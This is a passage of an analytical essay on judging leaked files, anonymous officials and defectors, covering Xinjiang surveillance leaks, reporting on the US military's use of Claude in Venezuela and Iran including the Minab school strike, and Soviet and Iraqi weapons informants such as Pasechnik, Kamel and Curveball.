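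Zenz also conceded that a malicious actor might leak false documents to discredit research on Xinjiang. He considered this implausible because the collection was so large and contained so much non-public material. Those features make wholesale forgery very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that any single Word document in the collection is authentic, including the transcripts of leaders' speeches, which have no official formatting.

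### The engineer and the emotion-recognition camera

The evidence that police tested emotion recognition on Uyghurs is much thinner. In May 2021 a software engineer told the BBC that he had installed such systems in Xinjiang police stations, as RNZ's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021) reported. The software is supposed to infer a person's state of mind from their face. He said his team placed the camera three metres from the subject, and he compared the system to a lie detector, according to Arise News. He also said officers used restraint chairs.

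The BBC withheld his name because he feared for his safety, and did not identify his company. He showed its reporters five photographs of Uyghur detainees and claimed that police had tested the system on them. Such photographs can show that people were in custody, but not what software was analysing the camera's pictures. A human rights advocate who saw the evidence found it shocking, but that reaction does not authenticate it.

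If he was telling the truth, he had first-hand knowledge of the installation, which makes him a useful witness on whether the system existed but a weaker one on what police did with its results. Towson University's *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs* (2021) quotes the advocate's objection that people under enormous pressure were "understandably nervous" and that the system took this as a sign of guilt. The objection is a good reason to distrust such software, but it does not show whether anyone was detained because of a reading.

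The Chinese embassy in London did not respond directly to the engineer's claims and said that all ethnic groups had guaranteed political and social rights. This response does not confirm the claims, since the embassy had denied documents that were almost certainly real. RNZ and other outlets repeated the BBC's story, which adds no support. The available evidence shows only that an engineer said police tested the system. A purchase order, a manual or testimony from a second engineer could change this assessment considerably.

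### The UN assessment and the response

The UN human rights office evaluated the leaks in its assessment of Xinjiang, OHCHR (2022), published at the end of August. It judged five collections "highly likely to be authentic" and credible "in support of other information", according to The Diplomat (2022): the China Cables, the Xinjiang Papers, the Karakax List, the Urumqi Police Database and the Police Files. The office also drew on first-hand accounts from former detainees and relatives of imprisoned people, as ICIJ reported. It concluded that China might have committed crimes against humanity.

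The wording is a sensible model for verifiers. The office used the files to support claims that also had other evidence, so it did not have to prove that each page was genuine.

Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, visited Xinjiang in May 2022 with state officials beside her at all times and could not speak to detained Uyghurs or their families, according to Amnesty International (2022). In the Police Files, ICIJ found a confidential plan for surveillance by local officers during an earlier visit, a 2018 tour of the region by European diplomats. A verifier therefore learns very little from an escorted visit, and a leak can help to explain why.

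China opposed the assessment's release in a diplomatic note, which appears in The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position*. China also published a counter-report that described the detentions as part of a programme of "de-radicalisation" and vocational training, according to CSW's *UN alleges China may have committed crimes against humanity* (2022).

A week after ICIJ published the China Cables, the US House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for a bill calling for sanctions on the Chinese officials responsible for the abuses in Xinjiang. ICIJ reported that Britain, the United States and Germany condemned the abuses after the Xinjiang Police Files appeared, and that an American spokesman said it was hard to imagine that China's highest leaders had not approved the campaign. But in October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding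 a debate on the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang.

### Evidence from later years

The Police Files end in 2018. In October 2019, according to Zenz, the Xinjiang authorities ordered local offices to clean up their data and move sensitive files to secure or offline systems. The leaks therefore contain little evidence of how police use the IJOP now.

Procurement records can supplement the leaked files. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) used government and corporate records to trace surveillance suppliers in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), the study covers more than 300,000 procurement records, which the researchers found by searching for terms common in the security system. These records document the state's own purchasing decisions, and using them puts no insider in danger. They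 can show that a police force ordered a system, but not whether it worked or whom officers used it to detain. The search might also have missed purchases with innocuous descriptions.

The newest leak concerns Chinese people abroad. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) examines confidential documents from Jinan University in Guangzhou, whose Big Data Center keeps a database on overseas Chinese. NetAskari, a newsletter that tracks Chinese cyber operations, first exposed the database. *Китай устроил массовую ИИ-слежку за своими гражданами по всему миру* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews, describes what appears to be the same system and claims that the authorities use AI to find ethnic Chinese they could recruit as spies. If both reports rely on NetAskari's discovery, they count as one source. The documents are good evidence that the university was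 collecting information for political work. The claim about AI and recruitment needs more support, such as records showing that the software selected someone and an official then approached them.

AI companies may hold evidence of that kind. In 2026 ICIJ described a suspected Chinese spy who posed as a journalist and sent a target named Hung a web link ending in "source=chatgpt.com". The ending suggests that the sender had used OpenAI's chatbot to find the page, but not who the sender worked for. OpenAI had separately found that Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to plan "cyber special operations". OpenAI could detect this because the users had chosen an American service, whereas the IJOP's records are on computers that the Chinese police control.

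## Unnamed officials on the American military's use of Claude in 2026

OpenAI could see Chinese police planning operations because the police used its service, but an AI company learns much less about what happens on a government's classified network. In early 2026, unnamed people supplied much of what the public learned about how the American military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some of them worked for an administration that was in a contract dispute with Anthropic.

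### What the sources said about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. The article, which To Vima republished, attributed this to "people familiar with the matter". They said the military had used the model through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company whose software is common in the Pentagon.

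Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), published the same day, cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done, but noted that the military had previously used the model to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence. Both stories are consistent with an analyst asking Claude to summarise a report during the raid, and also with a planner asking it which buildings to bomb.

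The two newsrooms may have talked to some of the same people, so a verifier should not assume the stories are independent. The stories differed on one detail. Axios first wrote that it was unclear whether the military had used Claude through Palantir, then two days later stated as fact that it had.

### Which rule applied?

According to the Journal, Anthropic's usage guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. Cuba and Venezuela said the raid killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel, but whether the military broke the guidelines depends on what Claude did. A person familiar with the company's talks with the Pentagon told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with its usage policy.

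Anthropic's spokesman said the company could not comment on whether the military had used Claude in any specific operation, and that all users had to follow its policies. The Pentagon declined to comment to the Journal. These refusals are almost worthless as evidence, since both organisations would probably have answered the same way if the story had been false. Anthropic's confidence is also hard to weigh without knowing how much of the military's use it could see. As far as anyone knows, Microsoft was sincere when it said it had found "no evidence to date" against the Israeli military.

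In the contract negotiations, Anthropic insisted on two narrower limits: no mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Nothing in the reports about the raid suggests that the military violated either limit, so the quarrel that followed is not evidence that it did.

### The question to Palantir

A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, in a way that suggested it might not approve. In an early version of the story, Axios quoted Anthropic as saying it "didn't make any such call to the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. That would have been true even if Anthropic had called Palantir instead. In a later version, Anthropic made a broader denial, saying it had not discussed specific operations with the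 department. It also said it had not discussed them with partners, including Palantir, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

Two days later, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive the question and implied disapproval because "people were shot" in the raid. Fortune (2026) repeated a report in The Hill that the Palantir executive had understood the question as disapproval. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Amodei denied that the company had raised any such concerns or gone beyond standard operating conversations with Palantir.

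Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, eventually gave its side of the episode under his own name, on a podcast in March (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Michael said he had wondered what would happen if the software went down, or refused a request, in "the next fight like this one". According to Ma, Anthropic called its inquiry routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access.

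By then the two sides disagreed mainly about what the question meant. The officials were describing the tone of a conversation between two companies, which they had probably heard about from Palantir. A recording could show what the Anthropic executive asked, but perhaps not why. Michael's fear could have been sincere even if Anthropic never meant to object, because he was worried about what a supplier might do later.

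His account also supports the original story that the military used Claude in Caracas, since he would otherwise have little reason to worry about losing it in the next such fight. The claim therefore no longer depends only on unnamed sources. But neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have said publicly what Claude did there.

### Why a motive does not make a report false

The administration gained from telling this story because it wanted Anthropic to drop its limits, and a contractor that seemed to question a successful raid looked unreliable. People close to Anthropic had reasons to play the episode down. The company wanted to keep a contract worth up to $200 million, and a source told Axios that some of its engineers were uneasy about working for the Pentagon. Palantir, which has extensive military contracts of its own, had a strong reason to tell the Pentagon promptly about any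 sign of trouble.

A source's motive to talk weakens their testimony only if it raises the chance of a false report by a larger factor than the chance of a true one. Suppose that without the dispute, an official would have had a 5% chance of telling a reporter about Anthropic's question if the company had asked it, and a 1% chance of making it up if it had not. The official's report would then be five times as likely if the company had asked the question. If the dispute triples both chances, to 15% and 3%, the ratio is still five. If it raises them to 15% and 10%, the ratio falls to 1.5. A verifier who initially saw a 20% chance that Anthropic had asked the question would raise that to 56% after the report if the ratio were five, but only to 27% if it were 1.5.

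The claim that Anthropic asked a question probably belongs nearer the higher ratio. Inventing it would have been risky, because people at both companies knew whether the conversation had taken place. Exaggerating the executive's tone would have been much safer.

Officials also made statements that are easier to believe because they weakened their own bargaining position. The senior official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Before Hegseth met Amodei, a defence official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". The senior official's claim that one of three rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, however, was an obvious way to put pressure on Anthropic, though it may still have been true. Within ten days Axios reported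 that Elon Musk's xAI had signed a contract to bring its model into classified systems.

Later events confirmed the threats. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth had met Amodei and given him until 27 February to give way. Otherwise he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to prioritise defence contracts. One source called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another called it "cordial". Anthropic did not give way. Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk. This shows that the unnamed officials knew what the Pentagon was planning, but not that they were right about the Palantir call.

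### AI in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline. The military was still using Claude during the phase-out, according to Ma. It also relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon had used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

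Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. The Decoder repeated earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. Both accounts may describe the same process. A suggested location becomes a target only after officers produce coordinates for it, so a journalist could reasonably say that Claude suggested targets even if an official reasonably said that it did not create them.

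Readers also can't infer much from the figure of 1,000 about how carefully people checked the suggestions, because the reports that give the total don't include the number of reviewers. Over 24 hours, one reviewer would have had 86 seconds for each suggestion, while 50 reviewers sharing the work would have had 72 minutes.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian officials said that at least 175 people had died. The evidence about the strike falls into very different categories:

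| Question | People speaking on the record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Did American missiles hit the school? | Trump blamed Iran in March. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack | Yes, according to the preliminary findings of a military inquiry |
| Was the targeting data out of date? | Trump said in July that old intelligence might have been to blame | Yes, the records still listed the school as a military site |
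| Did Maven recommend the site? | Central Command declined in March to say whether AI had a role | Yes, according to people involved in the internal review |
| Did Claude contribute to the recommendation? | Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played | No direct claim |
| Did officers check the data? | No public finding | Commanders bypassed warnings that it was old |

The evidence of American responsibility is much stronger than the unnamed officials' testimony alone. The Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, 2026, republished by the Oman Observer), and only the United States uses Tomahawks in this conflict. Satellite images also showed that a fence separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, and that play areas were added.

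Evidence such as satellite photographs of a crater does not show what software did in selecting the target. Claims about AI's role therefore rest on insiders' accounts and on inference.

In March, officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human. Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion more firmly in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, but much of his account was inference from usual practice. Former military leaders told him the base "would have been" on a list planners had compiled over many years, and that people would have reviewed it again in the last 48 hours. They knew how targeting normally works but could not say whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which might have revealed the school.

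Bloomberg later reported what sounds like the opposite. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation, in which people involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the school as one of the sites to attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

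Both accounts can be right. The military's records wrongly described the building, Maven used those records, and officers accepted the result. The original mistake was human, but the software helped bring it into a strike plan. Whether AI "chose" the school depends partly on what "chose" means, because the site may have been on a target list for years before Maven recommended it.

The evidence for the failure to check is stronger. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, officers had a reason to doubt the target from the platform itself. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised, an analyst had also noticed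 changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database.

Many people suspect that Claude picked the school, inferring this from reports that Claude worked inside Maven and that Maven recommended the school. Maven also draws on databases and other software, so it could have recommended the school without Claude. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, reported that Amodei did not know whether Claude was involved. This neither supports nor weakens the suspicion, because a supplier may not be able to see what its model does on a classified network.

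These sources had motives too. The inquiry was examining the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the old data, and Central Command, which was supposed to check it, so people at each had reason to blame the other. Officials who wanted the military to adopt AI quickly had reason to blame people instead of software. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported another such disagreement in July. His sources complained that commanders had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review and had "locked down" what investigators learned. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. As with the Palantir call, the two sides agreed on what had happened but not on why.

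### An approval button

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to hit the school. This was only his opinion, but he was very likely right, and Bloomberg's sources also described a human decision process. The Minab strike would therefore have complied with a promise to keep humans "involved", if that promise is read loosely.

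Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US Congress on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person who presses the button may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. The Israeli officer who approved Lavender's names spent about 20 seconds on each.

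Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the same hearing that AI can speed up targeting so much that it becomes hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement. The former officer Joseph Chapa urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions afterwards, and warned that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a particular recommendation. But an auditor would not need to know why the system made a recommendation to learn whether an officer had opened the warning about old data, how long he had looked at the file, or how often he had rejected earlier recommendations.

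Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven that help it flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military probably would not have made so many changes if it had been satisfied with the old checks. But the changes do not show which check failed at Minab, since a careful commander might have tightened all of them after a disaster.

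The investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike and submitted their findings to Central Command in April. These interviews are probably the best evidence of who saw Maven's recommendation and what they did with it. According to Cohen's sources, only a handful of officers had access to the interviews. Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Bloomberg's sources said senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since the elections in November.

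## Defectors and informants in biological and nuclear arms control

Outsiders still can't check the unnamed officials' accounts of the Minab strike, but investigators eventually checked several older disclosures about banned weapons. Soviet scientists gave British and American intelligence a largely accurate account of a secret biological weapons programme. An Iraqi refugee told German intelligence a made-up story about germ laboratories on trucks. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law correctly told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but they did not believe him.

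### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but lets them keep dangerous microbes for medicine and defence. It created no inspectorate. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme, using genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971.

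Western governments paid little attention to biological weapons because they assumed that only nuclear weapons mattered. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, recalls that they closed intelligence desks, moved specialists to other work and cut budgets. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. The CIA blamed weapons research, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Satellite photographs of the facility could not show whether anything had escaped or what its staff were growing, since a factory that makes anthrax vaccine can look much like one that makes anthrax.

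In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He directed one of the main institutes of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. British intelligence checked his identity, flew him to England within hours and questioned him over several years. He described a network of secret laboratories where several thousand staff worked on plague, anthrax and other diseases (Wright, 2001, *Vladimir Pasechnik*). He knew his own institute at first hand, and his questioners could go back to him whenever they learned something new.

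Britain and the United States used his account in private. On 14 May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow jointly protested about a large secret programme. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, show what was happening behind this denial. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the Foreign Ministry proposed in January 1990 to share some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet claims, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Officials met twice to draft Shevardnadze's denial before he met Baker. The papers are good corroboration because the officials who wrote them were trying to keep Pasechnik's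 story from being believed. But they can mislead. The day after the protest, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a letter with a very selective history of the programme.

British and American experts first visited the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States and gave an even broader account. *Biological weapons in the former Soviet Union* (Tucker, 1999) summarises a later interview in which he discussed the programme's size, the diseases it worked on and its military doctrine. Alibek could hardly have copied his story from the newspapers, because the British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993 (The Spectator, 1993). But he knew that Pasechnik had defected and could have guessed what Pasechnik had said.

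Russia confirmed the central claim in 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin said publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the convention. Yeltsin was exposing a government he had replaced, so the admission did him less harm than it would have done Gorbachev. Further visits followed under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. David Kelly, a British weapons expert who took part, concluded that they had "provided evidence of Soviet non-compliance from 1975 to 1991", according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. He also thought the process had "failed dramatically", because Russia never gave a full account of what it had done. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

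### What Alibek could not know

The Soviet military's records of the biological weapons programme are still secret, so historians depend heavily on people from Biopreparat. Zilinskas explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow top-level decisions. These managers learned some of what they knew about the military's work from army scientists, at work or in relaxed moments.

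Some of Alibek's best-known claims concern things he did not witness. He believed that the Red Army had deliberately infected German troops with tularemia, a disease that rodents carry, near Stalingrad in 1942. Alibek, who was born in 1950, relied on wartime medical data and an old officer's account. Other researchers think the outbreak was natural, because the disease was already common in the region and the war had left crops in the fields for rodents to eat. Soviet scientists had reportedly tested tularemia weapons on an island before the war, which makes Alibek's story possible but does not show that anyone used them.

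Alibek also suspected that Russian scientists had inserted genes from other viruses into smallpox. He inferred this partly from published experiments on a milder relative of the virus, and nobody has confirmed his suspicion. His evidence that Biopreparat developed weapons is much stronger, because he helped run it and Pasechnik had already described the same work.

### Hussein Kamel and the weapons that no longer existed

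After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked whether it had done so. General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the industries that built the weapons. He fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995.

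Iraq reacted to Kamel's defection before the inspectors had interviewed him. It could no longer control what they would learn, so it began to release documents and admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Much of the defection's effect therefore came from the government's fear of what Kamel might say. The inspectors had already weakened Iraq's denials that year by finding that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than any civilian use required.

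UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records a three-hour interview with Kamel in Amman on 22 August. Some of his answers added little because the inspectors had supplied the facts. For example, UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, suggested that there had been 25 biological missile warheads, and Kamel agreed. He was more useful when he contradicted Iraq's official story. He confirmed that engineers had designed uranium centrifuges at Rashdiyah, although Iraq still insisted that they had worked elsewhere. He also said that Saddam's guards were hiding two missile launchers and that weapons blueprints survived.

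Kamel also helped to authenticate evidence. The IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero showed him a page, received by fax that April, that purported to come from a letter to him. Kamel said it was a forgery and pointed out its mistakes. Zifferero replied that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion.

Most importantly, Kamel told them that the weapons were gone. He said he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons, and that "nothing remained" of the biological ones. Nikita Smidovich, another inspector, asked whether this had happened before or after inspections began, and Kamel said after. When Smidovich objected that inspectors had found no traces, Kamel said the destruction had happened before they came.

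Kamel's claim about the destruction of Iraq's weapons stayed out of public debate for more than seven years, until Newsweek reported it shortly before the 2003 invasion. Before then, a British minister had told Parliament in October 1995 that the inspectors' reports took account of "useful information" from Kamel (Hansard (1995)), and American analysts had cited what he revealed about nerve gas as a reason for concern. According to Democracy Now!, Newsweek wrote that inspectors had kept the claim quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. The CIA's spokesman called Newsweek's report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", although the UN's note contains the claim.

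Ekeus told the BBC that he did not believe Kamel, because Iraq had never proved that it had destroyed many of its biological weapons, and growth medium was still missing. In an interview with Middle East Quarterly after the defection, he said that the inspectors also lacked conclusive evidence about chemical agents that Iraq claimed to have destroyed secretly in 1991. Destroying weapons in secret had made Iraq's later compliance almost impossible to prove.

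Kamel was not always truthful. Fischer, who interviewed him for Time magazine in 1995, thought he was almost certainly lying when he denied having met CIA officers. But he had more to gain from exaggerating the weapons Iraq still had. He told the inspectors he would now work against Saddam's regime, and a hidden stockpile would have given other governments a reason to help him. He may also have wanted credit for disarming Iraq, which would explain why he stressed his own orders.

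The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and probably the last of its biological agents by 1992. A record of a private meeting in June 1995, before Kamel defected, supports this. Saddam told party members that Iraq had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's summary of *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). Kamel could not defend his account when it became important again, because the regime's men had killed him within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996.

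### One informant, a hundred reports

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi, arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. In 2000 the BND shared his account with the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which passed it to the CIA. His codename was Curveball.

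The BND did not let the Americans question Curveball. It told them that he would refuse to speak to Americans, and on some occasions that he spoke no English. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that he spoke English and Arabic in the interviews, which the Germans wrote up in German and the DIA translated into English. The DIA's human intelligence branch saw its job as only passing the reports on. It left analysts to judge whether he was honest, but they could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible.

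By September 2001 the DIA had distributed almost 100 reports from Curveball. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the American agencies' joint assessment, said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier assessments had said only that it could have them. The estimate cited multiple sources for its claims about the mobile laboratories, but apart from Curveball there were only three, with one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator five months earlier but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his claim in 2003.

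Many weak reports from one person can create false confidence. Suppose that each of Curveball's reports, taken alone, was 1.1 times as likely if the laboratories existed as if they did not. Someone who mistook 100 of them for independent evidence would raise 1.1 to the 100th power and get almost 14,000, which would increase an initial estimate of 20% to more than 99.9%. But if Curveball was lying, all 100 could be false, so together they should count for little more than a single detailed account.

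The estimate also called him "credible". Analysts apparently meant that his descriptions were technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy. The estimate did not mention that American intelligence had never been able to question him.

### The lost warnings

A presidential commission investigated the failure and reported in 2005. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* summarises several of the early warnings the commission found.

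| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met him once, to look for signs that he had survived a laboratory accident. The tests were inconclusive, but he seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English | The official told colleagues informally. CIA supervisors got the warning by email in February 2003 |
| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the mobile laboratories used | Analysts set this aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them |
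| April 2002 | A second foreign service said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | It still thought much of his reporting was true, and CIA analysts remained confident |
| January 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station reported that the Germans could not verify his information and called him "problematical" | The CIA let the secretary of state use his claims |

The analysts' explanation for the wall made their theory very hard to disprove, because even if they saw no laboratories, they could conclude that Iraq was hiding them. Their suspicion was reasonable, since they knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991, but the absence of evidence still did not support Curveball's claims.

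The main argument inside the CIA about the Iraqi defector known as Curveball took place in December 2002. Margaret Henoch, who handled relations with the Germans, argued that nobody had properly vetted him. She said the supporting evidence showed that he had been to certain places, but not that anyone had made weapons there. An analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated, and the analyst prevailed.

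A memo summarising the meeting added that American contractors had reproduced his design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later found that no one had built anything and only drawings existed. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible.

It is still unclear who at the CIA knew that Curveball might be a fabricator. Tyler Drumheller, the agency's division chief for Europe, said that a German representative had told him so in autumn 2002. Drumheller said he had warned John McLaughlin, the deputy director, and then George Tenet, the director, by phone on the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN. Both men denied being warned. Tenet wrote that the German later denied having used the word "fabricator". McLaughlin (2005) argued that an officer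 who heard such a warning should have issued a formal notice at once, which nobody did. Prados finds the two men's denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If every Curveball report had carried a written notice, it would have mattered much less whose memory was right.

On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council about the mobile laboratories, citing an "eye-witness account" that he said other sources had corroborated. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times in 2005 that they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. But the American reports placed him at a production run in 1998, when an accident killed 12 workers. Either he told different stories, or his account changed between the German files and Powell's speech. The CIA never got the transcripts that might have settled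 this before the war.

Joschka Fischer, Germany's foreign minister at the time, blamed the Americans for exaggerating the importance of the informant Curveball. According to Kundnani (2011), Fischer said Germany had always told them Curveball might be telling the truth or lying. The BND nevertheless let the Americans use his claims in public but refused to let them meet him.

### How investigators caught the lie

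After the invasion, investigators could talk to people who had known him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. The engineers he named as its designers had never heard of him. Relatives said he had been abroad when the fatal accident supposedly happened, and travel records confirmed it. The Iraq Survey Group found that two captured trailers, which the CIA had presented as mobile weapons plants, were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

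The CIA was slow to accept this. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that managers moved two analysts out of their jobs for "causing waves" after they questioned his reliability. In March 2004 the Germans let American officers interview him. He could not explain the wall, and the CIA withdrew his reports two months later.

In 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had invented the trucks and secret factories (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2011). He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam and was proud of the result, according to RFE/RL. He also said the BND had continued to take him seriously after his former boss contradicted him and he retracted his story, DefenceTalk reported. If so, the BND had an excellent check on his story and did not act on it.

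The CIA suspected that Curveball had lied so he could stay in Germany. In December 2002 Henoch noted that he had been more helpful when he needed assistance to settle there than after he got the equivalent of a permanent residence permit. He may have wanted both asylum and Saddam's fall. His admission that he lied to bring down Saddam doesn't prove that this was his motive, since it is a more flattering reason to lie than wanting a residence permit. The post-war investigation found no evidence that Iraqi exile groups had told him what to say.

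The agencies could not have judged informants by whether they asked for asylum, because Pasechnik, who was reliable, asked for it as well as Curveball, who was not. Their jobs were a better guide. The British confirmed Pasechnik's identity within hours, and Kamel's former role was widely known, but Curveball claimed a job he no longer had. His accounts were rich in technical detail, but a chemical engineer could have supplied much of it from general knowledge and published material. Details about people, dates and buildings were harder to invent without being caught, and his were wrong when checked.

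Documents from insiders can fail in the same way, although the photographs that the technician Mordechai Vanunu took inside Israel's secret nuclear plant in the 1980s were genuine. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome forged papers about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. They referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA did not examine them for months, while the IAEA recognised the forgery almost as soon as it received copies.

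### The power to interview Iraqis abroad

While the CIA was arguing about Curveball, inspectors in Iraq had an unusual power to find other witnesses. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) explains that they could interview anyone they chose, anywhere, including abroad, without Iraqi officials present. They could also help interviewees and their families leave Iraq. The resolution's text, quoted by the Acronym Institute, let the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM, use this power "at their discretion".

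The United States considered these interviews very important. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, worried about the practical and legal problems. Inspectors might have to take large families out of Iraq and look after them indefinitely, and a scientist might still have relatives who stayed behind. Under the resolution, Iraq had to allow access to its people, but nobody could force a frightened person to talk or leave.

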